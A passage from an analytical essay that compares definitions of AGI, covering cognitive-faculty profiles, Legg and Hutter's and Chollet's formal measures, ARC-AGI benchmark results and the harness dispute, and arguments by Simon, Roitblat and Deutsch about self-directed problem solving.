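Burnell and colleagues published their own list of ten mental faculties in March 2026, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. Eight are basic:

- perception, or taking in information from the senses or from text
- generation, or producing speech, text, movements and computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
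- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties to work together.

Three of the ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues list are knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which language models are good at. Burnell and colleagues count factual knowledge as part of memory and reading as part of perception, which leaves room in their list for metacognition, social cognition and executive functions. They also separate learning from memory, so a system that recalls old facts but can't update them fails at learning, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it fails at memory. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it.

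In this procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults with a secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall score, which avoids the dispute about averaging across faculties, though testers must still decide how to combine the tasks within each faculty.

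Burnell and colleagues do not name a profile that would count as AGI. They say that a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and that one above the median on all ten matches at least half of the people in the sample. Most people would not meet the second standard, because they are below the median on at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true proportion is higher, but still well under half. A system that met this standard would have more even abilities than most of the people in the sample.

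The framework has not yet produced a result for any real system. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also launched a competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, to develop the missing tests.

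In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for their definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither group has published a score for a model released in 2026. The 57% is the score of a system from August 2025, not an estimate for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They named five obstacles: abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, keeping track of location in a space, invented facts and continual learning. That year is nearly over, but the published scores are too old to test the prediction.

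### Whether human tests work on machines

Intelligence tests include tasks of little practical use, such as repeating a list of digits backward. The tests are informative because people who do well on them also tend to do well at many other things. This may not hold for machines. A few lines of code can reverse a list of any length, but that doesn't suggest the program could follow an argument. GPT-4 got full marks for remembering and rearranging short lists in text but zero for reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

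Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that reasoning tests predict how people will do on other mental tests but don't necessarily do so for AI, so they give reasoning the same 10% weight as everything else. Equal weights are sensible when we don't know which abilities matter most in a machine, but they don't show that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

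Krakauer treated AI models as test-takers and looked for the pattern Spearman had found in people. He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. All 28 correlations he could calculate reliably were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, a single common factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

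Models differ from human test-takers in ways that could produce these correlations, so the correlations don't necessarily show that models have general intelligence in an even purer form than people do. Each company designs its new models to beat its old ones, so later models generally score higher across tests. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share of variation explained by the common factor fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Krakauer cites an earlier study of 591 models, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which found a common factor that explained about 66% of the variation and concluded that it reflected achievement, or accumulated knowledge, more than intelligence.

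The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a drop in the share of variation explained by the common factor, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to companies specializing in different methods. But each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. A later figure of 64% comes from four models on four benchmarks, too few for a statistical test. A second factor seems to appear in that data, but he treats it as only suggestive.

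Krakauer concludes that AI is not moving toward AGI, because its abilities are becoming more varied instead of collapsing into one. That conclusion depends on using "general intelligence" to mean a correlation across a group of test-takers. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term for the abilities of a single system, which can improve while the correlation weakens. As the common factor shrank from 92% to 77%, the models' average score rose from 59% to 80%. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no variation and so no common factor, yet every model would be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

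His results do more to undermine the idea that one test can stand in for many. His five benchmarks test things that language models learn mostly from text, and the scores are correlated. None tests whether a model remembers yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, so a strong common factor across one set of benchmarks doesn't predict abilities outside it.

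A defender of the definition can reply that it tests each ability separately and does not need one ability to predict another. This reply works well when the test is close to the ability itself. If a system cannot say on Wednesday what someone told it on Monday, it lacks that kind of memory, whatever is going on inside it. The reply is weaker for Raven's puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as a direct measure of abstract reasoning, but a system might learn tricks for these puzzles without being able to find a rule in anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each faculty in several formats. A system that keeps succeeding as the format changes is less likely to be relying on tricks.

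A failure is usually easier to interpret than a success. If most adults can do a task and a system can't, the system doesn't match the range of human abilities, unless it failed only because of an awkward format. A success shows that the system can do that task, but researchers have to test it on other tasks to learn how far the ability extends. Burnell and colleagues expect, for example, that a system that is poor at planning will struggle with long, multi-step tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

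## AGI as learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently

Definitions based on work or mental abilities measure what a system can do when it is tested. Some researchers think intelligence is instead how well a system handles tasks it hasn't seen before, and a few have tried to express that idea as a formula.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg worked on one such formula with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into a single idea, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) put this idea into mathematical form:

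Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
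- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

An environment can be any game, puzzle or job that provides rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess. A player who takes longer to notice collects less, so faster learners score higher even though the formula has no separate term for learning speed.

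The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. A game that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favored simple ones to reward using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

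The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. It plays chess superbly but can do nothing else, and chess is only one environment, with a small weight. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had worked, and usually repeated the best one, would score higher.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that describes the environment and ruling out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so a real test could only try a sample. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition and expected practical tests to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that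 building a practical test was not straightforward.

The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. That weighting lets simple environments dominate the total. A realistic simulation of a hospital ward would take an enormous program to describe, so it would count for almost nothing compared with tic-tac-toe. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory information.

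### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that human intelligence, like physical fitness, is general only within limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible computer methods. He therefore rejects a single universal scale of intelligence and would test machines on the kinds of task that people can learn.

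His main argument is that a machine's skill at a task doesn't show that it has general intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. With unlimited data, even a lookup table could perform skillfully. It would store an enormous number of situations with the right action for each, and in a new situation copy the action from the nearest match.

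His example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the team video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

This is why Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which he measures using three quantities besides skill itself:

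- Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts. Chollet measures them as the share of a good solution that the system already contains. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a language model loses little by having read about medieval France when the task is a board game.
- Experience is the new, relevant information that the system receives during practice. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, because it has already absorbed the lesson, but it counts against a slow learner that still needs it.
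- Generalization difficulty is how far the final test departs from practice. It is the share of a good solution that a system would still have to work out, even with its initial knowledge and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly.

A small example illustrates generalization difficulty. Suppose a system is learning to label points on a line, and its practice examples are −0.75, labeled "no", and 0.15, labeled "yes". The shortest rule is "yes above zero", which fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct answer is "yes".

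For each task, Chollet multiplies skill by generalization difficulty and divides by priors plus experience. He weights the result by how much we value the task and averages over all tasks. He defines generalization difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate this score exactly either.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game and end up winning equally often, the first after 50 games and the second after five million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but not under Chollet's formula. To use invented numbers, suppose both start with 0.2 of a good solution and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The first system's experience comes to 0.6, and the second's comes to 6 because it needed the same lessons over and over. For each unit of skill, the first gets 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or about 0.63, and the second gets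 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 6), or about 0.08. By this measure, the first is nearly eight times as intelligent on this task.

The best reason to define AGI this way is that new tasks keep turning up. If a firm changes its accounting software, a good bookkeeper is useful again within a week or so. A system that needed millions of examples would not be useful again until its developers had collected them and retrained it. Chollet thinks skill is the right thing to measure in a machine that only has to do one task, such as playing chess, but not in one meant to handle what its makers did not plan for.

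A machine built with the ability to do every task that people do today would have almost nothing left to learn, and Chollet accepts that such a system would score poorly under his definition. Yet it would satisfy the definition in OpenAI's charter, and most people would probably call it AGI. Chollet can reply that the intelligence belongs to whoever built the machine, as he argues for a program in which an engineer has written down every answer. That reply is convincing for a chess program but harder to accept for a machine that could run a company.

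*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, makes a milder objection. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. Chollet does not claim that it can, and offers his definition as a useful one among several.

Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources. These resources include computing power, which is not part of the other two formulas. A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure by considering every computable environment and every possible future before each action. This would take unlimited computing power, so AIXI would not be intelligent by Wang's definition. Chollet counts only information, though he suggests that others could add computation,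 time, energy and risk.

### From colored grids to unfamiliar games

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees about three pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private so that developers could not train on them. The puzzles assume only what psychologists think people know from infancy, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Chollet designed the test this way to control for priors and experience without calculating them.

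ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but required longer chains of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the previous version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computing resources, scored 24%.

Chollet and Mike Knoop had by then set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. The foundation came to believe that leading models owed some of their skill at the grid puzzles to training on similar puzzles. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or which color each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning used the correct colors anyway, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. A developer can also have a model invent millions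 of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation does not claim to know whether any company did this on purpose.

Even without such training, the puzzles cover a narrow kind of problem. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that each has one correct answer, which the test-taker reaches by finding the simplest rule. Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, has broader doubts about what success on ARC-AGI shows. Chollet himself wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI".

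ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. A game goes like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim, and the screen never shows words, numbers or familiar symbols.
2. The player takes one action, such as pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. The picture changes, and the game waits for the next action.
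3. By trying things out, the player learns which objects move, what each action does and what seems to count as winning.
4. The level ends when the player reaches the hidden win condition. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

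The foundation scores each level that an AI system finishes by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squaring the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. If it is 10, a system that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level gets nothing, and later levels carry more weight. Squaring is harsh on people too, since someone who finished every level but always took 40% more actions than the baseline would score 51%.

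The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The number of actions is a proxy for what Chollet calls experience. The score doesn't measure priors, but the foundation tries to limit them by making the games unlike existing video games and the private games unlike the public ones.

### The scores and the harness dispute

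Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports the first published scores, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading at 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. Those scores used the second-best of ten human players as the baseline. The April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses the easier median baseline and puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

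Scores then rose quickly. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, about four times the previous record. Astra's scores in the two harnesses followed in September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

| Model | Date | Standard testing | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
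| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. Before each reply, a model like Astra produces long reasoning that the user doesn't see. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards this reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and, when the record gets too long, condenses the older material using a feature called compaction.

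The dispute over which is fairer began in July. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled it, since the same model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. With its reasoning preserved and compaction on, Sol scored 38.3%. The title says "tripled", but 38.3% is nearly five times the official 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the setup around it, and that agents do best when they remember what they have done.

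ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The harness included a strategy that worked only on some games, so the higher score partly measured the researchers' intelligence.

OpenAI's settings are different, because any customer can turn them on and OpenAI did not design them for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He would allow general-purpose settings if testers report them and the cost, but would rule out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and still thinks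 a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Astra's results suggest that memory accounts for most of the gap. When ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Oddly, "none" also beat "low" within the Standard harness, 35.2% to 17.5%, possibly because a model with its hidden reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

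Only the 62.7% is comparable with the 30.16% for Opus 5. News reports that set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, including TNW's, compared two different tests. The 99.9% seems fairer for a comparison with people, though, since the human players also remembered what they were thinking a move ago. The lower score still reveals a weakness, because Astra could have written down anything it needed but often failed to leave itself good enough notes.

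Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people did. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This efficiency surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. It found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game operates.

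Astra looks much less efficient when measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it covered the 55 private games in that test set once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost alongside score because the foundation regards efficiency as part of intelligence, but cost does not affect the score. The cost difference would matter more under Wang's definition, which includes limited resources.

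Priors are a bigger uncertainty. A developer could train a model on many invented games in the same format, and the model would then need fewer actions because it had already done much of its learning. ARC Prize suspected something like this with the grid puzzles. Its post on Astra reports no evidence of such training and no check for it. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind with little practice, but weaker evidence about how it would learn something very different.

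ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The small puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 are a narrow sample of those skills, and they have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra got one. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

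### Inferring a goal and choosing one

ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, defining it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. But each game's designer has already decided what counts as winning, and the standard prompt used in March told the model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The model still has the hard task of discovering the win condition, but it doesn't have to decide what is worth doing.

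ARC-AGI-3 tests something like the ability to infer a goal, but not the ability to choose a problem. A new employee infers a goal when she notices which monthly reports her manager praises and works out that they should fit on one page. If she then discovers that nobody uses the reports and starts looking into why customers keep leaving, she has chosen a problem.

The formal definitions also leave out where a system's goals come from. Legg and Hutter fix the agent's goal as collecting the most reward, and Chollet says he does not try to model why a system should pursue its goal. A system could learn every task it was given as efficiently as a person and still depend on someone else to supply the tasks.

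## AGI as finding and framing problems without being told

The self-directed problem-solving definition of AGI requires a system to notice, choose and frame problems for itself. Roitblat argues for such a definition in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) and in his earlier book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020). He relies on the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, examined in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Simon came to nearly the opposite conclusion about what machines would need.

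### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Simon calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of these features:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might pass through on the way. Simon calls such a representation a problem space.
3. The solver can also represent the moves from one state to another, including illegal ones it might want to consider.
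4. Anything the solver could learn about the problem fits into one or more of these problem spaces.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the physical world, the solver's model predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and searching.

An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these features. Simon's main example is designing a house without using a standard plan. The architect has no test at the outset for whether a design is right. Nobody could list every structure and material the architect might consider, which for Simon include geodesic domes, camel hides and ice. Drawings and models predict only roughly how the finished building will behave. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend.

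Even chess is partly ill structured. In principle each position has a best move, but finding it would take far too much computation, so a program chooses the move that scores highest on an approximate formula. Choosing a single move this way is a well-structured problem, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Simon concludes that hardly any problems are well structured to begin with, and that they become so while someone prepares them for a solver. He grants that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into this preparation.

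But Simon did not find the preparation mysterious. An architect remembers that a house needs a floor plan and a structure, that the structure includes utilities, and that these include heating. She then recalls or looks up the requirement that the heating keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, which gives her a well-structured problem. In Simon's model, a solver works on one such small problem at a time. Meanwhile, a retrieval system recognizes familiar features in the work so far and brings in new requirements, sub-goals and options from a large memory. He saw the same pattern in the British navy's procedure for designing a battleship, in which about fourteen departments each worked on a fairly well-structured part and then met to settle the conflicts between them.

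He also answered critics who said that the real problem solving is over once a problem has a structure. If they were right, only the first of several puzzles of the same type would be hard, since the same representation would work for all the rest. But people who have solved many sudoku puzzles can still find new ones hard.

Simon therefore saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems would require a new kind of process. He thought the programs of 1973 mostly lacked a very large memory from which they could retrieve information when it became relevant. Language models have something like that, so his account is more favorable to them than Roitblat's.

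Some problems are harder to structure than designing a house, where the architect can at least ask her client whether he likes the result. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, call problems of social policy "wicked" because they have no definitive description. People also disagree about what is good for the public and what is fair, so there is no neutral standard for judging a solution. For example, a planner who has to route a new road through a city answers to thousands of people who want different things from it.

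### Anthropogenic debt

In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Roitblat accepts this range as the standard for general intelligence, but points out that it includes the problems people solve when they build and use AI, such as deciding what a program should work on and how to represent it. A system that depends on people for those steps does not meet the standard, however well it does everything else.

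He describes machine learning as three sets of numbers: the inputs, the outputs and the parameters that the program adjusts to turn inputs into outputs. People decide what the inputs stand for and which outputs count as good. For generative AI, he lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the design of the network, the way words become numbers, the choice of problems, the measures of progress and the prompt. The only machine contribution he lists is adjusting the parameters.

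Roitblat calls the human share of the work anthropogenic debt because a model would have to take it over before it could be autonomous or generally intelligent. He compares giving a model full credit to congratulating a marathon runner who drove most of the course and walked across the line. He also argues that anyone who passed high school algebra can solve Einstein's equation *E = mc²* for a given mass, but formulating it required a new way of thinking about mass and energy.

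One of Roitblat's examples is a set of visual puzzles devised by the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each puzzle shows two groups of six simple drawings, and the solver has to name a visual feature, which could be of any kind, that every drawing in one group has and every drawing in the other lacks. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably well by changing the task. His network was given five drawings from each group and had to choose which of two further drawings belonged with the left-hand group, without stating what the feature was. He had first trained it on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence in the system was Kharagorgiev's.

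Roitblat finds the same dependence on human work in a 2024 medical study that compared a language model working alone with two groups of doctors, one of which could use the model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the doctors with access to it wrote theirs in a few minutes without training. Roitblat says the experiment really compared prompts. The difference in prompts probably explains part of the result, though a doctor can also get a good answer from a model and disregard it.

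This is also why Roitblat thinks generality means handling different kinds of problem. A pocket calculator can solve an almost endless number of sums, but they are all the same kind. A general system would also need to handle problems that are ill structured, fuzzy or lack the information to determine a single answer. Much of the difficulty of climate change, for instance, is deciding whether to treat it as a problem of emitting less carbon, removing what is already there or protecting places like Venice from the effects. Roitblat concedes that this may be too much to expect of a machine, but he says that ordinary people deal with smaller problems of this kind every day. A father whose son has stopped wanting to go to school must work out whether the trouble is bullying, boredom or lack of sleep before he can help.

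The list of 17 contributions is less convincing than the examples. Nobody designs her own neurons or invents the language she thinks in, and many people work on problems their employers chose. If everything a solver inherits counts as debt, people are heavily in debt too. The contributions most relevant to this definition are the ones somebody has to make again for each new problem: choosing it, representing it and deciding what would count as success. A system that inherited its architecture and training but did those things itself would be in much the same position as a well-taught adult. People did collectively invent their own notations and methods, as Roitblat could reply, but most definitions of AGI compare a system with a single person, and no single person invented more than a tiny part of what she uses.

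### The mutilated checkerboard

Roitblat uses a well-known puzzle to show how much can depend on the way a problem is represented. A checkerboard has 32 black squares and 32 red ones, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two neighboring squares, can cover it. If the two red squares at opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

Covering the 62 squares with 31 dominoes seems possible, since each domino covers two squares. The obvious method is to start laying dominoes, but a person can't try every arrangement, because even the complete board has more than 12 million coverings. The attempts are also misleading, because it is easy to place 30 dominoes and have two separate squares left over. That looks like a near miss, so the solver moves a few dominoes and tries again.

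The alternative is to stop arranging dominoes and count colors:

1. Neighboring squares always have different colors, so every domino covers one black square and one red square.
2. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 black squares and 31 red ones.
3. Opposite corners have the same color, so cutting them off leaves 32 black squares but only 30 red ones.
4. No arrangement of 31 dominoes can cover the board.

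The argument also explains the near misses. Once 30 dominoes have covered all the red squares, the two squares left are both black, and a domino can't cover them because two black squares never share an edge. Other attempts would fail for the same reason, even if they left different squares uncovered.

Trying every arrangement would eventually give the right answer for this board, but it would say nothing about a larger one. A board of 100 by 100 squares with opposite corners missing has 5,000 squares of one color and 4,998 of the other, so the counting argument settles it at once. (Counting can prove only that a covering is impossible. Equal numbers don't guarantee one, since no domino can cover a square that has lost all its neighbors.)

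Roitblat calls this an insight problem. Solvers can't tell whether a step brings the answer closer, because every attempt fails until they structure the problem correctly. He borrows a comparison from a 1990 paper by Craig Kaplan and Simon, in which someone groping for a diamond in a large dark room might do better to look for the light switch. He says AI models can search for either the diamond or the switch, but can't change from one search to the other unless their designers built in both. A model can also repeat the checkerboard argument because it has appeared so often on the web, so repeating it doesn't show that the model could find an argument nobody had written down.

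Simon's 1973 paper contains the beginnings of a reply. He observes that a proof that is out of reach in one representation may be easy in another, and that some programs could already use a second representation. Changing the representation can itself be a step in a wider search. A solver who keeps failing could try counting something, or look for a quantity that stays the same whatever she does. Roitblat himself says that coloring arguments are very common in tiling problems, so a student who has seen one before can recall it here, much as the architect recalls what she knows about heating.

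The first person to think of coloring could not have retrieved the idea, so the disagreement is strongest over representations that are new to everyone. Very few people ever invent one. If the definition requires only what people ordinarily do, which is to recognize that an idea from somewhere else would help, Simon's kind of process might be enough to meet it.

### Explanations, organisms and open-endedness

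The physicist David Deutsch also thinks AGI depends on producing something new, namely explanations. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19". A system that only extended past patterns would have predicted "19" again for 2000, but Deutsch expected "20" because he had an explanation of how calendars work.

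Deutsch argues that nobody can specify this ability by listing acceptable outputs. Suppose a customer orders a program to produce new explanations of dark matter and attaches a list of the explanations she would accept. A program that produced one of them would not meet the order, because she had already thought of it. In Simon's terms, part of the problem's structure is missing until the work is done. We can still judge an explanation once we have it. Deutsch's standard, from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains.

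Deutsch is sure that a computer could do this. A universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as we like, and a brain is a physical object. He thinks the obstacle is philosophical, since nobody yet understands enough about how people create explanations to write the program.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm could find and frame problems without being told. They say that a truly general AI would have to "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention", and so would have to be capable of wanting something. It would not have to be conscious, since in their account even a bacterium has goals, because it continually makes and repairs itself and acts to stay alive.

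Their argument depends on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a creature with goals. An engine block is meant for driving a car, but someone could also use it as a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list every use in advance or deduce one use from another. An algorithm, they say, can only make deductions from the categories its designers gave it. In their example, a robot needs to open a coconut and has only an engine block. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and has sharp corners, but it wouldn't know that these properties mattered more than the fact that the block can slide to the left.

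It is hard to get from "nobody can list the uses" to "no program can find a new one". A chess program contains no list of games, yet it plays games that nobody has played before. Roli and colleagues answer that it only recombines parts the programmers defined. Systems that learn from data do pick up categories that no programmer wrote down, but Roli and colleagues reply that people still chose the data and the function that the system maximizes. This may well show that the system's goals came from outside, but it doesn't show that the system could never discover that an engine block will crack a coconut. A robot that already aims to open coconuts can use that goal to decide which properties are worth investigating.

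If Deutsch is right about simulation, their conclusion about algorithms is wrong, but their definition could still hold. Even if a computer could have goals of its own, people could reasonably disagree about whether AGI requires them.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, takes a list of seven characteristics of general intelligence from Roitblat's 2020 book:

- reasoning
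- problem solving
- learning
- using common sense
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one knows

Jaeger thinks that formal methods can capture only the first three. He allows that a program may choose among tasks without anyone's direct involvement, but says it always does so on behalf of a person or organization. Nobody assigned an organism its most basic goal, which is to go on existing. One could object that natural selection shaped what organisms pursue, much as training shapes a model. Jaeger would answer that an organism builds and maintains itself, while a program runs on machinery that others provide and maintain.

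Open-endedness is a related idea that is easier to test. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined it in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies, and an observer studies the sequence and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

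Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after studying the first t artifacts.

- Novelty means that for any t and any later T, there is an artifact T′ after T for which L(t, T′) is greater than L(t, T). An observer who stops studying will eventually find the artifacts harder to predict.
- Learnability means that L(t′, T) is less than L(t, T) whenever t′ comes after t and before T. Studying more of the sequence always helps.

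A ticking clock isn't open-ended because, although it is learnable, it soon stops being novel. Static on an untuned television isn't open-ended either, since studying it never helps predict what comes next. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within its narrow domain, because its strategies surprised expert players, who could then learn from them. But people chose Go, and its rules determine who wins, so a system can be open-ended without finding or framing its own problems. Hughes and colleagues propose open-endedness as a requirement for superhuman intelligence, so it is not strictly a rival definition of AGI.

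### Four abilities that people run together

People who say that AGI must "set its own goals" may mean any of four abilities. Suppose an analyst works for a city bus company:

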